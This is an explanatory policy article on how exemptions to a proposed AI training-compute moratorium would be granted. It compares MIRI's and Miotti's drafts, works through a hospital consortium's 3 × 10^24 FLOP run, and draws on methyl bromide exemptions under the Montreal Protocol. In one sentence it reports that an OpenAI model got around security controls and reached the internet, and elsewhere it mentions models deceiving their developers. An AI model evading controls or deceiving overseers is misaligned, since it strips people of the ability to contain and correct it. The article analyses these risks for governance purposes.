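# Granting and reviewing exemptions to an AI training moratorium

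## What a training moratorium forbids and why exemptions arise

A training moratorium is a temporary or open-ended rule that forbids training AI models above a stated size. An exemption permits a training run that the rule would otherwise forbid. As far as public records show, no government had a binding moratorium in force in December 2026. But researchers and campaigners have published several draft agreements, some detailed enough to show where exemptions would arise.

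### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps until the model does well on a set of examples, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers of language models usually work in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes the second stage as reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Training that comes after the first large run is called post-training. During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test.

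The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast the chips perform these operations.

The people who draft these agreements would presumably cap what a model can do if they could, but nobody knows what a model will be capable of before training it, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The size of a training run follows from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so a developer can state it in advance and an inspector can check it. Chips are also easier to track than software. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence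 Research Institute, is a research group in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

FLOP is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slow end and in under seven months at the fast end. A fixed cap therefore gradually stops covering the models it was meant for, and the parties have to lower it. A cap can also forbid harmless runs, because a large run on a narrow subject may produce nothing dangerous. Exemptions exist mostly for this reason.

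### How high the cap should be

In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the training threshold open. The other four are MIRI's draft (Aaron Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). Each of these four would forbid training above a strict threshold, and three would also require monitoring or a licence above a lower one.

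| Proposal | Strict threshold (total FLOP) | Lower threshold (total FLOP) | Limits on chips or their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24, and 10^23 for post-training | 10^22, monitoring | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

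The strict thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each used at least ten times the compute that MIRI's cap would allow.

How many people would need an exemption depends heavily on where the compute cap is set. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would affect a handful of very rich companies. A cap of 10^24 would start to affect universities, hospitals and drug firms, and each later reduction to keep up with better algorithms would affect more of them.

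### Pause, slow down or neither

People disagree about whether to adopt any cap, and the debate moved quickly in the last weeks of 2026. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI will advance. He would use the pause to gain time, show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume the work as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

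Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). At the end of November, he repeated the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that cross certain capability thresholds than cap computing power. He proposes no values for these thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

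A worldwide agreement would remove the first reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to say outright whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. Exempting medical and scientific training runs would weaken the second reason, because fewer of the benefits would be at stake. How many fewer depends on whether the benefits come from specialised models or from the most capable general ones, which a medical exemption would not cover.

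Companies have meanwhile slowed down a little on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Lifland doubts that the pretraining delay will gain much time. His group's modelling suggests that a six-week delay, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is somewhat too low. These are the group's own estimates and the ranges are wide, but they suggest that a moratorium on large runs may achieve little if other AI research continues.

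The newest contribution came on 4 December from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He was answering Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a freshly pretrained model compresses text. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards, which is also a reason for MIRI's separate cap on post-training.

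Governments have been less enthusiastic. A June 2026 AFP report carried by Channels TV says American officials have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks handing China a decisive edge. It also says President Trump discussed cooperation on AI safety with China and signed an order giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release. Amodei mentions two later steps, a hotline with China for reporting incidents and a White House accord with AI companies. None of these measures caps training. However, Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.

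### The hospital consortium

Suppose a moratorium with MIRI's numbers were in force, and a consortium of hospitals wanted to train a biomedical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the strict threshold. The consortium has 1,024 H100s, the Nvidia chip that MIRI's draft uses as its reference. Its sponsoring state is the mid-sized country where it operates, which is responsible to the other parties for the training run.

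The length of the run depends on the chips. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse but fast way of storing numbers. Real runs never reach that peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate uses 50% utilisation.

- Speed of the cluster: 1,024 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.02 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- Work per day: 1.02 × 10^18 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.85 × 10^22 FLOP.
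- Length of the run: 3 × 10^24 ÷ 8.85 × 10^22 ≈ 34 days.
- Time to reach the cap: 10^24 ÷ 8.85 × 10^22 ≈ 11.3 days, so the run passes it on day 12.

The run would pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold for monitoring in under three hours. An H100 is about half as fast at 16-bit precision, so the whole run would take 68 days, but its FLOP count and legal position would be the same. The cluster is 64 times the size at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. MIRI estimates very roughly that 16 such chips cost $500,000, so the consortium's chips would cost roughly $32 million.

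The consortium would need no exemption under the other three proposals, since 3 × 10^24 FLOP is below all of their caps. It might still need a licence, because the cluster's peak speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second is above the licensing thresholds in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

### Below the threshold, outside the definition, exempt

Training that a moratorium allows can fall into any of three legal positions, and calling all of it "exempt" hides the differences. Small changes to the consortium's plan would move it from one position to another.

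If the developer cut the run to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about ten days' work, it would fall below the strict threshold and the moratorium would not forbid it. MIRI's draft would still require the developer to report the code, the data and the estimated FLOP to the technical body, a permanent expert staff, as it does for any training above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve. These requirements can be as demanding as an exemption procedure, but the run starts out permitted under the agreement.

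A training cap would not cover the consortium if it only used an existing model to read scans, because running a model is inference. Barnett's version of the regime explicitly allows inference on existing models to continue. Coverage can also depend on who is training the model. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which probably excludes a group of hospitals, whatever the size of its model.

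MIRI's draft restricts AI research in one article and caps training in another. The research article explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, which the consortium could easily misread as permission for its training run.

The original plan, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is above the cap and inside the definition, so it can go ahead only with an exemption. In MIRI's draft, the technical body may authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Starting from an existing model would not necessarily remove the need for an exemption, because further training with 3 × 10^23 FLOP is well under the general cap but three times the cap on post-training. In either version, the run is prohibited by default, so the consortium has to show why it should go ahead.

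### Two ways to get it wrong

Whoever decides on the consortium's application could mistakenly approve a dangerous run or refuse a harmless one. Demanding more proof makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, and only better evidence makes both rarer.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, gives the fullest account of why a wrong approval may be impossible to undo. His "catastrophically dangerous" models include those that could cause great harm directly, those that could do much to help build such models, and those that someone could modify to do either. Deleting such a model afterward does not solve the problem, because nobody can prove to other states that every copy is gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many checkpoints. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap external drive. A frontier model may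 take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so authorities would have to watch small clusters everywhere, which is far harder than watching a few large ones. MIRI has a strong prior view about how likely catastrophe is, but this part of the argument does not depend on it.

A wrong refusal looks easier to correct than a wrong approval, because the consortium keeps its chips and data and can apply again. Its patients may not be able to wait, though. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a death during a delay is as irreversible as any harm from a wrong approval. The two mistakes still differ in scale, and a reviewer can reverse a refusal before the harm grows but cannot recall a model that has been copied.

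Let p be the probability that a training run is dangerous, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Approving the run is better on average than refusing it when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. If L is ten thousand times B, the reviewer should approve only when p is below about 1 in 10,000. For a narrow biomedical model, p might well be lower than that. But no one can currently estimate p nearly that precisely, so in practice the decision depends on who has to produce the evidence and what happens when it is inconclusive.

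Reviewers may also discover that a model they approved is dangerous, but they are unlikely to learn that a model they refused would have been harmless, because nobody trained it. A reviewer who worries about blame will therefore lean towards refusing. Refusal has a further risk if the applicant's chips are not already monitored, since the applicant could train the model in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten find that clusters of around 1,000 H100s are hard to identify from the air because their cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary hotel, supermarket or hospital.

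A middle course is to approve the run and test the model during training. MIRI's technical body could ask for data from checkpoints and halt the run if the results were alarming. This limits the damage only if the tests detect a danger early enough, since someone could keep a checkpoint after the run is halted. The consortium's last end-of-day checkpoint under the cap, on day 11, would have received about 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training.

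## What published pause proposals say about exemptions

The hospital consortium needs an exemption under MIRI's rules, so the wording of MIRI's exemption clause determines whom the consortium would have to persuade. The one-paragraph clause has two versions that work quite differently. A treaty that the campaigner Andrea Miotti drafted in 2023 has no exemption clause. Miotti and others also proposed exempting only a single international laboratory.

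### Two versions of MIRI's draft

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears to be the earlier version, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has no date, but its notes discuss the state of the art "as of August 2025". The authors stress that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

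*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the thresholds but redesigns the institutions. MIRI first published the agreement in November 2025. The approval rules in the current text date from May 2026 or earlier, since they match MIRI's summary from that month.

The two versions put different bodies in charge. The book version would create a new international agency open to every state, with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected for two-year terms. In the later version, the council would start with only the United States and China, and a technical body would work under it. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules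 faster. The notes to the book version had already mentioned a two-country treaty as an alternative in which each side would give up less autonomy.

Under a definition in both versions, the parties must assume that anyone who trains above the limits without explicit authorisation aims to build superintelligence. MIRI's draft allows states to answer credible evidence of such an attempt with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military action. An attack on a hospital's data centre is unlikely, but the consortium would enter any dispute as a presumed builder of superintelligence, so it has a strong reason to get written permission first.

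### Runs below the cap

The later version applies some of the rules for runs below the cap to exempt runs as well. One example of a run below the cap is the consortium's smaller plan of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still far above the monitored threshold.

Under Article IV of the book version, the sponsoring state reports the run before it starts and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run counts as approved if the agency has not answered after 30 days, but the agency can extend this deadline by notice as often as it likes. A state that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's director or to the council.

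The 30-day rule protects the consortium if the agency loses the file, but does little if the agency is slow or reluctant. Even when the rule works as intended, the hospitals wait a month to start ten days of training.

In its notes, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the rule for runs of this size as "reporting but not approval", a balance between letting people benefit from training that looks safe and keeping the power to stop larger runs. That description does not quite fit the clause, which lets the agency refuse a run if its staff do not get enough access to the data. The clause also treats silence as approval, which would be unnecessary if nobody needed approval. Under the notes' description, the consortium could start as soon as its state had filed the report, but the clause's wording requires it to wait for an answer or for the 30 days to pass.

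Scher and colleagues dropped both the remark and the 30 days. In their version, the American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors have no deadline and need give no grounds, so the run cannot start if either of them fails to respond. Scher and colleagues do not explain this change, although they write throughout about parties that do not trust each other and need to check compliance for themselves. A consortium in a mid-sized third country would therefore need the approval of two foreign governments.

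The inspectors also check the training code against a whitelist of techniques that the technical body maintains. Runs above the monitored threshold may use only these techniques. The whitelist mainly helps enforce the agreement's restrictions on AI research, since an unfamiliar method in someone's code is evidence of forbidden research. This is a clever way to detect violations, but it would also flag a hospital statistician who had invented a harmless technique for training on scans. The technical body can add techniques to the list, but the article gives applicants no way to request an addition.

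### Runs above the cap

Both versions allow exemptions, called carve-outs, for training above 10^24 FLOP. Both give the same examples: safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with other activities that the director considers safe. Safety evaluations can involve training because evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if misused, and the draft's definition of training includes such fine-tuning.

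In the book version, the agency can authorise a carve-out only if two-thirds of the council vote for it, which is ten members if all fifteen take part. In the later version, the technical body authorises the carve-out, which stands unless the United States or China vetoes it.

This route looks easier for the consortium because nobody on the council has to vote in favour, but two other provisions make it harder. First, both inspectors must give written approval for every run above the monitored threshold, and an exempt run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is well above it. Read literally, the draft would require the consortium to get the technical body's authorisation, avoid a veto from either government, and then get a signature from each government's inspector, so each government would have two chances to stop the run. Second, the veto has no deadline. The draft doesn't specify whether a veto on day 20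 of the consortium's 34-day run would oblige the hospitals to stop.

Some of the later version's wording seems to be left over from the earlier one. Both versions allow a carve-out to create a presumption that the agency, or the technical body, will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. That made sense when the agency approved runs, but the later version also requires approval from the inspectors, whom the presumption does not bind.

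Neither version sets an expiry date for a carve-out or limits the size of the run that a carve-out can allow. Neither gives a test for "safe", and the director may not have to apply that word to medical technology, because the phrase about safety may describe only the "other activities" at the end of the list. The authors warn that a real treaty would put much of its detail in annexes that they have not written.

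It is also unclear whether a carve-out can cover a single training run. The clause concerns activities, which suggests that a carve-out would cover a whole field, and there is no procedure for a single applicant to request one. The consortium might have to wait for the technical body to write a rule for medical technology, and that rule might not cover its run.

The technical body's definition of medical technology would matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese language model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The consortium's run is exactly that size, so a reviewer would have to tell the two apart by their data and by what the models could do. MIRI's summary describes the exemption as one for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the clause itself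 omits the word "narrow". A developer could therefore train a general language model, add a large collection of medical journals and apply for the same exemption.

Starting from an existing model would trigger the lower cap on post-training, because any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. The stated reason is that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with publicly available weights. States cannot stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications. The carve-out clause does not mention the post-training cap. It covers runs above 10^24 FLOP and offers a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The two rules therefore conflict for a consortium that uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt an open model, since the run would exceed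 the post-training cap but fall in the range where approval is presumed.

### Other ways past the cap

An applicant who could not get a carve-out might look for another route, and the drafts leave three open.

One alternative to a carve-out is to raise the cap for everybody. In the book version, the council can change the thresholds by simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to grant a carve-out. Letting every company train at 3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore take fewer votes than letting one group of hospitals do so. The book doesn't explain this difference, which may be unintended. In the later version, either of the two governments can block both kinds of decision, so the difference no longer exists.

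If a state discovers a run already under way above the thresholds, it must report and halt the run, which can resume only with the approval of the agency or, in the later version, the technical body. This rule is presumably meant for secret projects. But the book version does not mention a council vote on resuming a run, so an applicant who started without permission might need less consent than one who asked first. The presumption about superintelligence would deter most people from trying this. A sentence applying the carve-out rules to resumed runs would close the gap.

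The third is to divide the work. The consortium could train its model with 10^24 FLOP, the most the cap allows, and then continue in separate post-training runs of 10^23 FLOP each. Twenty of these would bring the total to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without any single run exceeding its limit. Neither version includes a way to tell one long run from twenty short ones, or a rule that adds successive runs together. In the later version, the inspectors could refuse to sign the next instalment when they noticed the pattern. In the book version, the agency would have to spot it within 30 days or send notice that it needed more time.

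### A treaty with no exemptions

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a simpler rule with no exemption clause. Each state would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. GPT-4 and all other existing models above the cap would become illegal to run, whereas MIRI's draft would let them stay in service.

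Each state would itself regulate training runs between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, such as information security, accident probability estimates, predictions of dangerous abilities and outside audits. These runs would not need international approval, so the consortium's smaller plan of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would have to satisfy only its own government.

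Developers could train models above 10^24 FLOP only if the cap changed for everyone. States would review the cap at least once a year in Geneva, and they expect to lower it as training methods improve. They would also commit to negotiating a new international agency, which could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that people could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. A hospital consortium could not meet this standard even by showing beyond reasonable doubt that its model could only read scans, because that would not be evidence that superintelligence was safe.

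Allowing no exemptions has advantages, because nobody can lobby for one and inspectors need to establish only how much computing a run used. But even a rule this simple depends on its definitions. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while the consortium plans to use 8-bit ones, and the treaty gives no rule for converting between them. If officials converted them in proportion to the number of bits, four 8-bit operations would count as one 32-bit operation, and the consortium's 3 × 10^24 would shrink to 7.5 × 10^23, making its forbidden run legal without an exemption. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

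Miotti later moved to the much higher cap in *A Narrow Path*. The consortium would not need an exemption under that cap, but it would also allow much larger general models.

### One exempt laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper first written with Akash Wasil, proposed the same cap a month before the treaty appeared, with a single exception. Only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an institution that governments would set up together, could train above the cap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a highly secure institution with computers cut off from the internet. Member states would share the benefits of its work.

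The case for MAGIC starts from the claim that companies racing each other have little time for safety. Regulators who test a model after training may also be too late, because the model may have gained dangerous abilities along the way. A laboratory without rivals could go slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start with models no more capable than existing ones, redesign them until they are provably safe, and only then build slightly more capable ones. If the laboratory could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

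Critics object that no builder is safe. The cap exists because nobody knows how to control very capable AI, and a model that escapes control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, many governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and it will be hard to explain why only MAGIC may. If the cap is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, it might be catastrophic for MAGIC to exceed it too. Critics also argue that a flat ban is easier to defend in public, because people will more readily accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build than that it is too dangerous for them to build.

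Scher and colleagues share the central premise. They reject a joint international project, along with the other alternatives to their plan, because they say nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". But one of their possible conditions for ending the moratorium is a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution, alongside a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems.

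A wide range of models fall between clearly safe and possibly catastrophic, and their danger depends partly on who holds them. A model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen is much less dangerous in a sealed laboratory than on the open internet. MAGIC would reduce the risks from theft, misuse and haste, but it would do much less about a model that deceives its own developers, which is the risk that worries MIRI most.

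The objection also bears mainly on the later stages of the plan. Models at the level of GPT-4, Hausenloy and colleagues' example, have been in public use for years, so rebuilding them more safely adds little danger. Their promise to stop and wait is the best available answer for the later stages, though they made it in their original case, not in reply to this criticism. The promise's value depends on how good the proof of safety is, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. They also acknowledge that if MAGIC found ways to get the same ability from smaller models and the methods leaked, others could apply them to the largest models.

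Another weakness is that the sole holder of an exemption would help decide whether it deserved one. According to Miotti in *Taking control*, MAGIC would enforce the cap, regulate developers below it or certify other regulators to do so, and proceed with powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence of safety. A separate review board would at least give that decision to someone other than the exemption holder.

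The hospitals could not train their own model under this arrangement, but they might persuade MAGIC to train it for them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they mention medical breakthroughs as an early goal. MAGIC would check the results for safety before releasing them. In some versions of the plan, it would also run a "compute bank" that outside users could access remotely under monitoring. Either option would give the hospitals some of what they wanted, but on MAGIC's schedule.

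### Exceptions that companies make for themselves

By late 2023 Anthropic and the testing organisation ARC Evaluations had put forward responsible scaling policies, in which a developer tests its models as they grow and takes precautions when the tests reveal dangerous abilities. Miotti objected in *Taking control* that a company could set its own policy aside if it believed that a competitor was creating unacceptable risk. The company would decide for itself what counted as an emergency and which competitors were irresponsible enough to justify doing so, and in a race almost any developer could find such a competitor.

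The limits that companies set for themselves in 2026 are also voluntary. Anthropic, for example, would presumably need no outside vote to shorten its 14-day wait before using new models in research.

### Who approves, by what vote and for how long

In the table, "blank" means that the text leaves the point open. The rows for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP describe ordinary approval, and the other rows describe exemptions from the cap.

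| Proposal and size of run | Who approves | Vote | If nobody answers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Article IV*, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency | None | Approved after 30 days, unless the agency extends the time | Blank |
| *Article IV*, above 10^24 | The agency, with the council | Two-thirds of the council | Forbidden | Blank |
| Scher and colleagues, 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors on site | Both must sign | Forbidden | Blank |
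| Scher and colleagues, above 10^24 | The technical body, then apparently both inspectors | None, but either government can veto | Forbidden until the technical body acts; deadline for a veto blank | Blank |
| Miotti's treaty, above 10^24 | Nobody; a future agency could lift the cap for all | Blank | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, above 10^24 | MAGIC alone may train, if it can prove safety | Blank | MAGIC stops and waits | Blank |

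## Who has the authority to approve an exemption

Depending on the published draft, the hospitals' application would go to a council of states, to a technical body that two governments can overrule, or to nobody. Alternatively, each state could decide for itself and notify the others, or all the parties could decide together at a conference, on expert advice. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, decide exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide at a conference, and the treaty's records show how much governments requested and received in each year since 2005.

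### Five possible deciders

A national regulator could probably approve exemptions the quickest. Its staff know the hospitals and the local law, and they can visit the data centre and prosecute anyone who lies on the form. Governments already license sensitive technology this way. The US, for example, restricts sales of advanced chips to China but licenses some, such as those of Nvidia's H200, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

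The state sponsoring an exempt run would get most of the benefits, such as better care for its patients and perhaps a new industry, while every country would share the harm from a dangerous model. A government with a leading AI company would have an even stronger motive to approve a run, and its rivals might then relax their own standards. Notifying other states after the run would be too late to help. A waiting period in which they could object would help more, but it would give them a share in the decision.

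An international technical body could apply the same standard to an American company and a hospital in a mid-sized country, whether or not the sponsoring state had a seat on a council. But many of the people who can judge a large training run have worked for the companies that run them, or hope to, so the staff may come to share the companies' views. The staff also depend on whoever pays them. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council's members fund the technical body, appoint its director for four years and can dismiss the director at any time. Dismissal requires the agreement of both the United States and China, but either could refuse the director a second term, so a director who wanted one would hesitate to authorise a run that either government disliked.

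A council of states has more authority than a staff of experts, because the governments that must enforce the moratorium make the decision themselves. They can also weigh questions that experts have no special standing to answer, such as whether it is fair for one country to have a medical model that others may not build. However, governments trade votes. A delegate whose country has its own application pending has an obvious reason to support the hospitals in return for the sponsoring state's support. A sponsoring state without a seat would have to offer something other than a vote, perhaps a trade concession.

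Dual approval suits two rivals that don't trust each other or an international staff, since an exemption that both have signed is unlikely to give one side a secret advantage. It is worse for everyone else, because a tariff dispute between the two could delay the hospitals' exemption for months. Scher and colleagues would let the council invite other states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not vote, so the sponsoring state could get a hearing at most.

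A conference of all the parties would give the sponsoring state a vote equal to any other's. Approval would be slow, because such conferences usually meet once a year. A large meeting also has to rely heavily on whoever prepares its papers.

### How the votes add up

In a council of two states, any voting rule that requires more than half the votes gives each state a veto. A simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require two votes.

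In a council of fifteen, an exemption needs ten votes for a two-thirds majority, so six members can block it. The ten elected members in MIRI's book version could approve an exemption even if all five permanent members voted no. A sponsoring state without a seat needs ten of the fifteen votes, while one with a seat needs nine of the other fourteen. That is only slightly easier, so a seat is valuable mostly because its holder can trade its vote. If three members are absent, eight votes are enough under a rule that counts votes cast, but a rule that counts all members still requires ten. *Article IV* requires a "two thirds majority vote of the Executive Council", which could mean either.

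Suppose each member approves an exemption with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two members both approve with probability p². The chance that at least ten of fifteen members approve is the sum, for k from 10 to 15, of C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the fifteen members. The chance that a conference of 190 states deciding by consensus approves is p^190.

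| Chance that each member agrees | Both of 2 | At least 10 of 15 | All of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 15% | Practically 0 |
| 70% | 49% | 72% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 99.8% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 98% | Practically 100% | 15% |

The larger council rejects more of the applications that divide its members evenly and passes nearly all of those that most members like. If members usually judge danger correctly, it will approve fewer dangerous applications and reject fewer safe ones than a pair would. Real votes are not independent, though. Six allies who always vote together can block any application, just as one state can in a council of two. The last column shows that consensus among many states works only if almost all of them are willing not to block applications they mildly dislike.

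### The test for a critical use of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas. Farmers inject it into soil before planting, and warehouses use it to fumigate stored goods. Because it destroys ozone, the Montreal Protocol banned developed countries from producing or importing it after 1 January 2005, and developing countries ten years later. The ban did not cover quarantine treatment of traded goods or use as a raw material for other chemicals. Any other use required a critical-use exemption.

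The parties agreed the test in 1997, in UNEP's *Decision IX/6* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme). A use counts as critical only if the state that nominates it determines that:

- losing the gas for that use would cause a significant market disruption; and
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops.

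Even then, the parties should permit new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, existing stocks cannot meet their needs, and someone is making a proper effort to develop alternatives. Developed countries must show that they have research programmes to develop them.

The parties asked their expert panel to check every part of this test except market disruption, which the nominating state judges alone. An equivalent rule for AI would let the sponsoring state decide how badly its patients needed the model, while foreign experts checked whether a smaller model would be enough.

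### From the farm to the conference

In the United States, growers who want an exemption to use methyl bromide apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government reviews the applications, combines them into one national nomination and sends it to the treaty's secretariat. A specialist committee examines the nomination and reports through the broader Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or declare itself "unable to assess" and ask for more information. The treaty's parties decide at their annual meeting, and the EPA turns their decision into an American rule. Each round takes up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

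The US exemption for methyl bromide use in 2009 took more than two years to go from nomination to final rule. The US government sent its nomination, which covered 15 crops or uses, on 15 December 2006 (*2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*). The parties to the Montreal Protocol made a "consensus decision" at their nineteenth meeting (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 2009). The EPA issued its final rule only in April 2009, when a third of the year had passed.

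The international part alone is faster. For use in 2025, governments sent nominations in January 2024, the committee met in March, the panel published its final report in August, and the parties then decided. On that schedule, the hospitals would wait most of a year to start a 34-day run, and longer if their government first needed time to collect applications.

### The dispute of 2003 and 2004

In the first round, the parties met in Nairobi in November 2003 and failed to agree on the exemptions for 2005. They called an extraordinary meeting in Montreal for March 2004, nine months before the ban would begin. *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which sends reporters to environmental negotiations, gives a detailed account.

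The United States, which had made by far the largest request, argued that its farmers had no economically feasible alternative and wanted exemptions lasting several years. The European Community wanted yearly reviews, smaller amounts each time and a review process better protected from lobbying. Developing countries that had already given up most of their methyl bromide complained that they had agreed to exceptions only for minimal uses, and feared that their farmers would have to compete with American and European growers who still had it. A British minister told Parliament the following month that critical uses should not phase the pesticide "back in" (Hansard (2004)). The European Commission (2004) admitted, however, that some EU states were also demanding far-reaching exemptions.

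The parties compromised by approving 13,256 tonnes of use by eleven countries but capping each country's new production and imports at 30% of its 1991 level. The permitted production adds up to 12,153 tonnes, so the countries had to take about 1,100 tonnes from stocks. The American share of production was 7,659 tonnes. The exemptions covered only 2005, and the parties put off the American request for multi-year exemptions to a later meeting.

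Stocks were contentious because the test forbids new production if existing stocks are sufficient. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes that the parties eventually let the United States use in 2005. UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) notes that private owners of such stocks may not make them available to exempted growers. That is a reasonable justification for some new production, but it also means that a company could keep its stock and let growers ask for more. An AI applicant might similarly request a new training run because the company that owned a suitable model would not share it.

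### Requested and approved

At their regular meeting later in 2004, the parties raised the total for 2005 to 16,050 tonnes. UNEP lists the amounts for developed countries since then, in tonnes:

| Year | All requests | All approvals | Approved | US request | US approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86% | 9,386 | 8,082 |
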